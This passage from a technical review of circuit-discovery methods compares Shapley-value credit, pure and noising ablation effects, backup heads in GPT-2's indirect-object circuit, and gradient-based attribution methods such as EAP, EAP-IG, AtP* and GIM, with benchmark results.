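Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the size of the interaction from the curvature of the network. Let $\delta_M$ and $\delta_R$ be the changes in the two players' outputs when the three-name prompt replaces the ordinary one, taken in the direction back to the ordinary prompt. Let $g(s,t)$ be the logit difference after adding $s\,\delta_M+t\,\delta_R$ to the corrupted residual stream. The pure effect is $g(1,0)-g(0,0)$ and the noising effect is $g(1,1)-g(0,1)$. Subtracting them gives

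$$\text{noising}-\text{pure}=\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt=\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_R,$$

where $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference, averaged over the region between the four runs. The two effects are equal if the later layers are linear (up to a constant) in that region, or if the change of prompt leaves one of the players unaffected. They can differ more when the prompts are further apart.

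How much an average can hide therefore depends partly on the corrupted prompt. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two effects over all heads is 0.51 when the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names and 0.92 when it only swaps the two names. In GPT-2 medium, with three unrelated names, the correlation is 0.15.

Making the prompts more alike does not remove the problem. With swapped names, all four of the circuit's induction heads fall outside the top 26 in the noising ranking, including head 5.5, which ranks second with three-name prompts. The swapped prompts still contain a repeated name, so the test cannot reveal heads that detect repeated names.

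Networks built by hand may also make single ablation look better than it is. Tracr turns code into transformer weights, and researchers use the resulting networks to test circuit-finding methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component on any input in 99 of 129 Tracr programs. In those programs, averaging the two effects cannot improve on either one.

### Backup heads with and without the name movers

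Measuring a head against everything else does not show which components it overlaps with, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablated each of the eight documented backups together with the three name movers. The next table gives each backup's ablation effect with the name movers active and with them ablated. The second figure and the mean are calculated here. The second figure is the first plus the published interaction, and the mean of the two is the backup's Shapley value in a two-player game between the backup and the name-mover group, while all other heads stay active.

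| Backup | Name movers active | Name movers ablated | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 9.7 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 10.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 10.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 10.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| 11.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Head 10.2 fits the hand-worked backup game well. It does little while the name movers are active and much more without them, and averaging raises its score from 0.05 to 0.18. The same calculation gives head 11.2 a score near zero, because that head hurts the intact model but helps once the name movers are gone, and the two effects almost cancel. A ranking by this average would put 11.2 next to 9.0, which has almost no effect with or without the name movers.

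Head 11.2 also has the largest change in the table. Its effect grows by 0.60, more than half of the eight heads' total growth of 1.06. The effect goes well past zero, whereas it would only have reached zero if the head's opposition had merely faded as the name movers' signal disappeared.

Negative name mover 10.7 also began to help in Wang and colleagues' knockout. It changes sign in the same way, from −1.25 to 0.27, so its mean is −0.49.

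Three of the four backups that behave most like name movers, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, hardly interact with the primaries as a group, with interactions of at most 0.02 in size. This is unsurprising for 9.0, which is too early in the network to respond. All three do overlap with the rest of the model as a whole, and for 10.10 the pure effect exceeds the noising effect by 0.37. The published interactions do not show which components account for that overlap, but the primaries evidently account for little of it.

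This is harder to reconcile with the strong recovery of backups in the conditional co-ablation experiments. Gong and colleagues found that the average damage from ablating one backup roughly doubled once the primaries were removed. In the table above, the average rises from 0.06 to 0.19, but only from 0.12 to 0.18 without head 11.2.

The two papers can agree on individual heads. Gong and colleagues found that the direct contribution of head 10.6 rises from 0.07 to 0.21 after they remove the primaries. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the effect of ablating 10.6 rises by 0.10.

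The methods differ in at least two ways that could matter, one of which is how they replace an ablated output. Gong and colleagues' main experiment sets it to zero, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues substitute the head's output on the three-name prompt. A name mover's substituted output may still carry a name, though one from the three-name prompt, so later heads still receive a name signal of roughly normal size. Zeroing removes that signal and may cause a stronger response.

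The scores also measure different things. Conditional co-ablation measures changes in all the logits, while the table measures only the difference between the logits of two names. A backup can have more influence on other tokens without changing that difference. The published numbers are not enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

Averaging works better when a component's effect has the same sign with or without the other component. In GPT-2 small's circuit for completing a year so that it falls after an earlier one, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated pairs of early MLP layers by replacing their outputs with averages. Ablating MLP 1 reduces performance by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 reduces it by 0.517, and ablating both reduces it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate reductions. The Shapley values calculated from these figures are 0.48 and 0.63, with each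 layer receiving half of the extra 0.216. Each layer helps whether or not the other is ablated, so neither average hides a change of sign.

### The circuit against all the other heads

The largest cancellation appears when one player is the circuit's 26 heads and the other is the 118 heads outside it. Ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other heads lowers it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 heads lowers it by 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. This is true for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few extreme prompts do not explain it.

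The heads outside the circuit thus help by 1.44 when the circuit is active. When the circuit is already ablated, removing them raises the logit difference by 1.08, which means that they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. The Shapley values (arithmetic) are

$$\phi_{\text{circuit}}=\tfrac12\big[4.75+(3.68-1.44)\big]\approx3.5,\qquad \phi_{\text{others}}=\tfrac12\big[1.44-1.08\big]=0.18.$$

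The 118 heads together receive 0.18, the same score that backup 10.2 received in its game against the name movers. One of these scores lies between two modest positive effects, and the other between a large benefit and a large harm.

The Shapley averages correct an error in the separate ablations. The two separate losses add up to 6.19, much more than the joint loss of 3.68, which is the reverse of the usual error. The Shapley values add up to the joint loss, as the efficiency axiom requires. But for a researcher who wants to know whether a circuit is complete, the useful number is 1.44, which is what the model loses when only the circuit remains. The figure of 0.18 would make the omission look trivial.

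### The range of a head's contributions

Aghilar and colleagues measured all 1,024 coalitions of ten heads, made up of the three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, and one head from each of three earlier types. They replaced ablated outputs with averages taken from 30 three-name sentences. They repeated the enumeration for five samples of 30 prompts, which took about 21 minutes in total on one processor.

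The paper defines a coalition as the set of heads left unchanged and its value as a loss, the negative logit difference. A head's gain is how much switching it on reduces that loss, so a positive gain means that the head helps. Yet the paper also calls a head's gain on joining the empty coalition its activation-patching score, a term that usually refers to changing one head in an intact model.

The results support the first description. Head 8.6's score for joining the empty coalition is 0.467 in the ten-head game and 0.017 in a 26-head game. If this score were the effect of ablating 8.6 in the intact model, adding heads to the game would not change it. The score must therefore measure what 8.6 adds while the other heads in the game are ablated.

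This changes the meaning of the paper's main claim about the circuit, that first-order patching barely detects heads 4.11, 9.9 and 10.0. These heads add little or do harm when switched on alone, but all three have clear effects, between 0.29 and 0.45, under Vaidyanathan and colleagues' noising test.

The effect of head 9.9 also depends heavily on the definition of "alone". Switching it on while nine other heads are ablated lowers the logit difference by 0.05, but its pure effect is 2.575. The pure effect uses a saved output that the S-inhibition heads had already steered to the right name, while the coalition game recomputes the head's output without them.

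From a head's smallest gain, its largest gain and its gain $\pi_i$ on joining the empty coalition, Aghilar and colleagues define

$$U_i=\min_C \text{gain}(i\mid C),\qquad R_i=\pi_i-U_i,\qquad S_i=\max_C \text{gain}(i\mid C)-\pi_i,$$

and call these the unique, redundant and synergistic parts. In the hand-worked backup game, the primary gets $(U,R,S)=(1-r,\,r,\,0)$ and the backup gets $(0,\,r,\,0)$. Each head's Shapley value there is $U+R/2$ (arithmetic). The three-part profile shows that all of the backup's score comes from overlap, which the single number $r/2$ does not. It does not divide credit, though, because both heads receive the full $r$ as their redundant part. Like the Shapley value, it also cannot tell a dormant backup from an equal partner.

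Head 9.6 has the most extreme profile of the ten. It adds 0.153 when it joins the empty coalition, and its values are $U=-1.214$, $R=1.368$ and $S=0.038$. The negative minimum, $U$, was reliable across the five samples, and the head's negative noising effect in the other study supports it. The paper does not identify the coalition that produces this minimum.

Six of the ten heads have a positive minimum marginal contribution: all four S-inhibition heads, induction head 5.5 and duplicate-token head 3.0. Their contributions are therefore positive in every coalition in this game, so their Shapley values must be positive too. The minima don't determine the sign of the Shapley value for previous-token head 4.11 or the three name movers.

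Unlike the average, the minimum and maximum can each depend on a single unusual coalition out of the 512 that a head can join. Some of these coalitions have a weight of only 1/1,260 in the Shapley value (arithmetic). A large negative $U$ therefore shows that a head can do harm, but not how often it does.

The ranges are wider still in the 26-head extension. Head 10.7's effect on the logit difference varies from −2.02 to 1.78, and is 1.05 when it is the only active head of the 26. Ahmad and colleagues list it as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a word the model already favours. If so, the same function may produce both signs, because the head would suppress the right name when the circuit is working and, when the circuit is ablated, the wrong name that the remaining heads favour.

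These larger figures are less certain. Twenty-six heads form 67 million coalitions, too many to enumerate at the speed of the ten-head run, and a sample can miss the true extremes. The list of heads also differs from the documented circuit. It includes 5.6, 11.3 and 11.6 but omits 9.7, 10.2 and 11.9, one of which is the clearest backup in the earlier table.

### What pairwise scores mix up

Aghilar and colleagues argue that a single signed score for each pair of components has the same fault as a single score for each component. Their proof uses the exclusive-or (XOR) of three binary inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

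If one input is unknown and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output is $\frac12$ whatever the other two are. Every coalition with a missing input therefore has value $\frac12$, and the value moves to 0 or 1 only when all three inputs are present. The whole effect, $+\frac12$ or $-\frac12$, comes from the three inputs together.

Pairwise interaction scores that count only effects belonging to the pair itself give every pair here zero. Others also include a share of the effects that involve more inputs. The Shapley interaction index, for example, averages the pair's joint effect over contexts. That effect is $\pm\frac12$ when the third input is present and zero when it is absent. The two cases have equal weight, so each pair scores $\pm\frac14$.

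The sign then depends only on whether the correct output is 1 or 0. When coalitions consist of active components, researchers commonly read a negative pair score as redundancy, but no input in this function can replace another. Aghilar and colleagues' profile gives each input $(U,R,S)=(0,0,\frac12)$, since an input has no effect until the other two are present and then reduces the error by $\frac12$.

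The comparison is somewhat uneven because the pair scores use the output as the value function, while the profile uses the squared error. If both used the reduction in error, every pair would score $+\frac14$ under the Shapley interaction index, and the misleading minus sign would disappear (arithmetic). The problem of scores that give every pair zero would remain, but only because those scores stop at pairs. Computing the three-way interaction makes it easy to see. Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers this model and is not a general impossibility result.

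If the value is the reduction in error, ordinary Shapley values give each of the three XOR inputs one third of $\frac12$, or $\frac16$. Three interchangeable copies that together supply $\frac12$ would also get $\frac16$ each, although their profile would be $(0,\frac12,0)$. The truncated formula in *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* would give the XOR inputs zero, because it omits interactions among more than two inputs. The paper justifies this truncation for systems in which larger interactions are weak or mostly redundant.

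The indirect-object task does contain an effect that needs three heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* scores sets of heads by how well transplanting their outputs from another run reproduces the behaviour, and treats a score of 0.9 as sufficient. In GPT-2 small, no single head scores above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, but three S-inhibition heads together reach 0.9. If the empty set scores zero, the Shapley values of these three heads, calculated over just the three of them, sum to at least 0.9 and so average at least 0.3. That average is over four times the score of any one of them alone.

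Even when redundancy and synergy are scored separately, different mechanisms can get the same label. Aghilar and colleagues report both scores for pairs of heads, based on the most extreme contexts. In their 26-head game, pairs of a negative name mover and an S-inhibition head score as strongly redundant. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same sign for all eight such pairs, but the two kinds of head do different jobs. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by negative name mover 10.7, from 1.25 logits to 0.62. This reduces the benefit of ablating 10.7, so the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate effects even though neither head substitutes for the other.

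The two studies agree better about heads that form a chain. In the ten-head game, pairs of induction and S-inhibition heads average 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues likewise found, in all 36 pairs they tested, that an S-inhibition head has less effect when an earlier head that supplies it is missing. The exact synergy figures are uncertain because Aghilar and colleagues elsewhere describe a net score of 0.193 as the strongest of any pair, which is below this group's average of about 0.38.

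*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) also starts from interventions but defines the parts of an effect through a lattice of possible overlaps among causes. Any such breakdown gives more detail than a Shapley value but is harder to use for sorting components.

### When one number is enough

Ranking heads requires a single number, and the mean of the pure and noising effects works rather well in this circuit. Based on the published ranks, no head outside the circuit has a pure effect above 0.076 or a noising effect above 0.294, so none can have a mean above 0.185. Fifteen circuit heads have a calculated mean above that. Ranking by the mean therefore puts at least fifteen circuit heads ahead of every head outside the circuit, while ranking by either effect alone puts an outside head at rank 13.

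Some heads that rank low by one of the effects rank high by the mean. Name mover 9.6 ranks 142nd by noising and 8th by the mean. Head 4.11, which detects the previous token, ranks 62nd by the pure effect and 13th by the mean. Backup 11.2 and the two negative name movers remain near the bottom because their means are negative, so finding influential heads, rather than just helpful ones, requires ranking by absolute value.

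Pruning also needs an order in which to remove heads. The Shapley value has the advantage of not depending on one arbitrary starting state, but pruning starts from the intact model and follows one sequence of ablations. Removing head 11.2 first would improve the logit difference by 0.36, while removing it after the name movers would reduce the difference by 0.24. The head's average of −0.06 predicts neither result, so remeasuring the remaining heads after each removal would be more reliable.

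Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend keeping the interaction as a diagnostic when explaining what a head does, instead of trying to eliminate it. In a two-player game this requires no extra runs, because the mean and difference of the two effects are enough to recover both. In a larger game, a researcher who samples coalitions for Shapley values could group each head's contributions by how many other heads were active. Contributions from a head like 8.6 should then grow as more heads are active, while those from a head like 10.0 should shrink, even if their averages are the same.

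## Gradient methods changed to allow for compensation

Averaging a head's pure and noising effects takes two patched runs per head. Gradient methods score every component from a few passes through the model, but their scores can be wrong in two ways. The gradient can be a poor estimate of the effect of ablating a component. Even an accurate estimate can understate a component's contribution, because other components can compensate when it is ablated.

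These two errors can offset each other. In the backup game with $r=0.7$ and a backup that switches on sharply, the primary's gradient score is 1, its ablation effect is 0.3, and its Shapley value is 0.65. Measuring the ablation effect exactly would remove the estimation error, but the score would then be 0.35 below the Shapley value instead of 0.35 above it.

### Attribution patching against exact patching

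*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced EAP, which uses attribution patching to score edges. In a small transformer that completes Python docstrings, EAP scores matched those from exact activation patching only weakly, with a linear fit explaining 27% of the variance ($R^2=0.27$).

The line had a slope of 0.531, and Syed and colleagues concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. That doesn't follow, because a weak correlation alone flattens the line. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 means that the two sets of scores have nearly the same spread.

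Some individual edges got inflated scores. When the researchers gradually moved the activation for these edges from its clean value to its corrupted one, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off. Extrapolating linearly from the clean value therefore overestimated the effect. Saturation in the intact model causes the opposite error, because the curve starts flat and the gradient underestimates the effect.

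Some value functions also make the gradient useless. KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's output probabilities are from the intact model's, has its minimum of zero at the intact model. Its gradient there is therefore zero, so EAP would give every edge a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using measures such as logit difference.

Despite the weak match, EAP recovered published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. But overlap with a published circuit is a poor test. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the published indirect-object circuit reproduced 0% of the model's performance.

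### Averaging the gradient along a path

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* proposed EAP-IG, which replaces the single gradient with an average. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts (the vectors that enter the first layer), and let $h_w$ be the input to a later component $w$. The score of the edge from $u$ to $w$ is

$$(a_u-a'_u)^{\top}\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial v}{\partial h_w}\Big|_{x'+\frac km(x-x')}.$$

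*Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that EAP-IG averages gradients to catch edges that matter even though the output is locally flat at the clean prompt. On a subject-verb agreement task with circuits of about 250 edges, the EAP circuit overlapped more with the activation-patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did. But the EAP circuit reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, while the other two circuits reproduced it well. EAP probably missed one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP layer.

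Whether a path average also reduces the undercount depends on what moves along the path. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, distinguish a version that moves one head at a time from one that moves all components together. Consider the output $\min(1,x+y)$ with both variables at 1:

- If $x$ moves to 0 while $y$ stays at 1, the output never changes. The score of $x$ is 0, which is exactly its single-ablation effect.
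- If both move together, the slope is 1 on the half of the path nearer zero and 0 on the other half. Each variable gets ½, its Shapley value.

Moving one head at a time removes only the estimation error, whereas moving the heads jointly can also give credit for redundancy. EAP-IG only loosely follows such a joint path, because it interpolates the input embeddings and lets the later components respond. The outputs of these components need not change linearly, and their scores need not add up to the total change.

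The one-at-a-time version is also hard to justify because it takes more compute than exact patching. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten steps per head take 10,240 backward passes for each prompt, while exact patching would need only 1,024 forward passes.

### AtP* and saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which attribution patching misses components that exact patching would find. Their method, AtP*, adds a correction for each.

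One situation is saturated attention, where a single attention weight is close to 1. A head scores each position it can attend to by taking the dot product of the current position's query vector and that position's key vector. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. When attention is saturated, a small change in the highest score barely affects the weights, but a large change can affect them noticeably.

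Suppose one of two positions has an attention weight of 0.999. The derivative of this weight with respect to its score is $0.999\times0.001\approx0.001$. Patching in another prompt's key lowers the score by 6.9, which makes the two positions' scores equal, so the weight falls by 0.499. Multiplying the derivative by the change in score gives an estimated fall of only 0.007.

The query-key correction avoids drawing a straight line through the softmax. It takes the query or key from the other prompt, recomputes the attention weights exactly, and multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to them:

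$$(w-w_{\text{patched}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial w}.$$

The method still uses a linear approximation, but only for the part of the network after the attention weights. Applying the method to all queries and keys takes less computation in total than two forward passes.

### AtP* and cancelling effects

The other situation arises when a component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

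The correction, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers. Each time, it blocks the gradient that flows through one layer's output, which amounts to holding that output at its clean value. If $\hat I_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked, the final score for one pair of prompts is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell\big|.$$

Suppose one later layer in a ten-layer model produces the whole indirect effect. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, blocking that later layer gives 1, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.01. The score is $(0+1+8\times0.01)/9=0.12$, close to the true total effect of 0.1.

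GradDrop was designed to correct the estimation error, but it also offsets a little of the undercount. If the later layer cancelled the component completely, exact patching would give 0 and GradDrop would still give $1/9$. That value shrinks as models get deeper, to $1/31$ with 32 layers. GradDrop does not raise a dormant backup's score, because blocking gradients does not change any activation and the backup's gradient in the intact model is zero on every route. This is consistent with GradDrop's modest score of 0.665 at finding GPT-2's documented backups from the intact model.

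GradDrop improved results most for three neurons in Pythia-12B. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect. For the neuron with the ratio of 12.2, later components cancelled more than nine-tenths of the direct effect, if the direct and total effects had the same sign. Kramár and colleagues treated the small remaining total effect as the true answer, and they acknowledge that compensation may cause further misses that their evaluation does not count.

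The AtP* paper also describes a check for components that the method may have missed. After the highest-ranked components are patched exactly, the check patches random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, it compares the average effect of the subsets that contain that component with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect still undiscovered.

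This comparison gives an unbiased estimate of the single-ablation effect only if components do not interact. If they do interact, it measures what a component adds while some others are missing, which is a point on the diagonal of Owen's function. Kramár and colleagues treat the difference between the two as bias and keep it small by patching few components at a time. That difference would be useful to someone looking for redundancy.

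Kramár et al. (2024) tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most influential components with less computation than any alternative they tried. AtP* improved on it further, and for attention components most of that improvement came from the query-key correction. GradDrop helped with single prompt pairs but less with averages over many pairs, because cancellation tends to differ from prompt to prompt. They recommended the full AtP* for single pairs, the query-key correction alone for attention components over many prompts, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many prompts.

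### Redundant positions inside one attention head

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of redundancy within a single head. Suppose a head attends to three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the positions hold the values 1, 1 and 0. Its output is the weighted sum, 1.

Let $a_j$ be the attention score of position $j$, $s_j$ its weight and $V_j$ its value. The derivative of the output with respect to one score is

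$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_k s_k\,(V_j-V_k).$$

For the first position this is $0.5\times[0.5\times(1-1)+0\times(1-0)]=0$, and the second position gives the same result. Raising either score takes weight away from the other position, which holds the same value, so the output doesn't change.

Exact ablation of either of the first two scores alone also shows no effect. Setting the first score to minus infinity gives weights of 0, 1 and 0, and the output is still 1. Only ablating both scores moves the weight to the third position and lowers the output to 0. The Shapley values are therefore ½ each, as in any two-player game where either player alone is enough to produce the full output.

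The query-key correction does not remove the undercount here, even though it estimates the effect of a single ablation exactly. It computes that ablating the first score changes the weights by −0.5 and +0.5, multiplies both changes by a value of 1, and adds them to get zero.

Edin and colleagues then looked for this pattern in trained language models. Among the most influential 1% of attention weights, they counted a case whenever at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal effects on the output per unit of weight. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In Llama 3.2 1B, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone.

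### Changing the backward pass

Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), leaves the forward run alone and changes three steps of the backward pass.

The first change raises the softmax temperature, which makes the weights more equal before the method computes the gradient. This has no effect in the example above, because a weight of exactly zero stays at zero, but real softmax weights are always positive. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the formula gives each of the first two scores a gradient of 0.005. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2, the value Edin and colleagues use, changes the weights to about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The same formula then gives 0.031, about six times as much. The exact derivative at that temperature includes an extra factor of ½, which makes the increase about threefold instead.

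This change is meant to correct the undercount. In tests on Llama 3.2 1B, the modified gradient was closer than the ordinary gradient to the effect of ablating both scores together. If the attributions for a redundant pair add up to the pair's joint effect, they match its Shapley values on average, because the efficiency axiom makes the Shapley values add up to the same total. But the temperature is a rule of thumb. Edin and colleagues concede that they assume every disturbance affects all the interacting scores at once, which may not be true when the disturbance comes from an early layer.

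The second change treats the factor in LayerNorm as a constant. This removes the self-repair caused by rescaling, so it also corrects an undercount.

The third change divides the gradient by two wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues illustrate it with $X=3$ and weights of 4 and 5, which give a query of 12, a key of 15 and a product of 180. Setting $X$ to zero therefore lowers the product by 180. Multiplying the gradient by $X$ gives $3\times(4\times15+12\times5)=360$, because it counts the change through the query and the change through the key in full. Halving the gradient reduces this to 180, which matches the actual drop.

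Halving also gives each factor its Shapley value. Ablating either factor removes the full 180, so the two single-ablation effects add up to twice the total, and the Shapley values are 90 each. This is an AND game, in which single ablation gives too much credit rather than too little. However, halving worsens the estimate of the single-ablation effect for a head that feeds only the query, since that effect would be 180, not 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by two is too coarse in such cases.

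To test GIM's three changes separately, Edin and colleagues scored the words of an input and measured how much the model's prediction weakened after they removed the highest-ranked words. Across six datasets and five models, the full method averaged 0.67, compared with 0.66 without the temperature change, 0.55 without the LayerNorm change, and 0.36 without the halving (averages calculated here from the published results). The benefit of the temperature change was somewhat clearer, but still small, on a second measure that keeps only the highest-ranked words. The temperature change, which corrects for redundant attention scores, therefore contributes little to GIM's performance on input words. They did not run the same comparison for circuits.

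### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang try to predict the single-ablation effect more accurately. Let $\delta$ be the change in a component's activation and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. The estimation error of attribution patching is

$$E=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\Phi(\delta),$$

where $\Phi$ is a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the size of $\delta$ when the network is smooth enough.

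They asked whether the curvature comes from the patched component or from the layers after it. For MLP neurons, they compared the second derivative of the neuron's activation function with that of the whole network. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large across three model families, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r=0.04$). A correction that used only the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The error therefore comes mainly from how later layers respond to the patch.

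Storing the full Hessian $H$ would take too much memory, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$. One backward pass gives the gradient $g$, and a second, through the scalar $g\cdot\delta$, gives $H\delta$. Taking the dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$ and halving it gives the missing term. A single step can overshoot when the patch is large, so a multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ parts and corrects each one. The bound on the remaining error falls as $1/K^2$.

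The next table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of effects across heads.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
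| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | 89.5 |

The correction works well on the indirect-object task in two of the three models. On factual prompts, it removes only a small part of the error. Zhang and Wang also report reductions of 72% to 90% for attention heads in general, but these are medians over many heads, most of which had small errors before the correction.

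Some of the remaining error may come from a mismatch between the estimated and measured interventions rather than from the approximation. Integrated gradients for one head at a time should approach the measured effect as the number of steps grows, but on Pythia-410M their error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. The paper does not discuss this possible mismatch.

GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 model-task pairs where Zhang and Wang compared them. This is partly because the test penalises any credit beyond the single-ablation effect, and two of GIM's changes are meant to add such credit. In a separate comparison over 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, GIM did reduce the error for attention heads, from 4.4% to 2.6%, while AtP* reduced it to 2.9% and the second-order correction to 1.0%.

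The correction can help a circuit search find an important head that attribution patching underestimates. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, previous-token head 4.11 has a measured effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. With the correction, the estimate rises to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The overall ranking of heads hardly changes, but the estimated top 20 now contains all of the true top 20 heads, up from 19.

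### Screening, flagging and cost

Zhang and Wang suggest a three-stage procedure called Screen-Flag-Fix. It scores all components by attribution patching, flags those with a high value of

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|},$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the attribution-patching score, and corrects only the flagged ones. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the components whose true error exceeded half the effect, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

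On GPT-2, correcting only the flagged heads reportedly gives 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But $\tilde R$ contains the second-order term, so computing it for every component already gives the size of the one-step correction. Flagging can save computation only if the correction is more computationally demanding, such as the multi-step version or exact patching.

In the main comparison, the correction needs two backward passes per head for one step. Exact patching would then take less compute, since it needs only one forward pass per head. An appendix instead describes two backward passes per prompt for all heads together, which is consistent with the reported GPT-2 times of 0.4 seconds per prompt for attribution patching and 1.1 with the correction. For models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, Zhang and Wang report 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task.

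Handling all heads together raises a mathematical problem. Let $\delta$ now contain the changes in all the heads, and $H_{ij}$ the second derivatives that involve heads $i$ and $j$. The part of the product that belongs to head $i$ is

$$\delta_i^{\top}(H\delta)_i=\delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\delta_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\delta_j.$$

Computing the single-ablation effect requires only the first term. The sum also includes the head's interactions with every other head, and the appendix doesn't explain how to separate these from the first term.

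### Why an exact estimate can still be zero

An undercounted component lacks those unwanted interactions. In the two-component backup game with $r=1$, the output changes linearly with each component when the other is held fixed. The isolated second-order term is therefore zero, and attribution patching is already exact. Both components have a single-ablation effect of zero, which greater accuracy cannot change.

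Keeping the cross terms raises the primary's score from $1-r$ to $1-r/2$ and the backup's from 0 to $r/2$, which are their Shapley values. The second derivative of the output with respect to both components is $-r$, and half of its size is added to each score. The same arithmetic gives Shapley values for any output that is quadratic in the sizes of the ablations, if each ablation shifts a component by a fixed amount. One product for all the heads could therefore estimate Shapley values to second order with little compute, though Zhang and Wang do not propose this. The estimate would fail under full saturation. At $x=y=1$, the function $\min(1,x+y)$ is flat in every direction, so its second derivatives are zero too.

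More recent work still estimates the single-ablation effect. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small sample of components exactly and use the errors to correct the scores of the rest. On one prompt, they sample components from across the range of scores and add the median error to the score of each unmeasured component. They use the remaining computation to measure the components with the largest scores. For MLP neurons in Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computation to measure only the components with the largest scores.

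When Zhang and colleagues have many prompts, they learn each component's typical error from a few of them. This reduced the error in the components' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion. They point out that accurate effects for isolated components do not guarantee that a circuit made from those components will work. Their learned correction would remove the gradient-based credit from a primary component whose backup switches on sharply.

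### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, tests the circuits themselves. For its main score, an experimenter ranks the edges, keeps a growing share of them, and plots the circuit's performance relative to the full model's at each size. The score is the area under this curve. It can exceed 1 because a circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out edges that work against the right answer.

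Edin and colleagues report averages of 2.13 for GIM, 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP across eleven combinations of model and task. Exact patching of every edge was feasible in only three cases. The table combines their figures with those for the five-step correction, which Zhang and Wang evaluated separately.

| Edge score | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
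|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Five-step correction | 2.24 | 1.76 | 1.33 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| Exact patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

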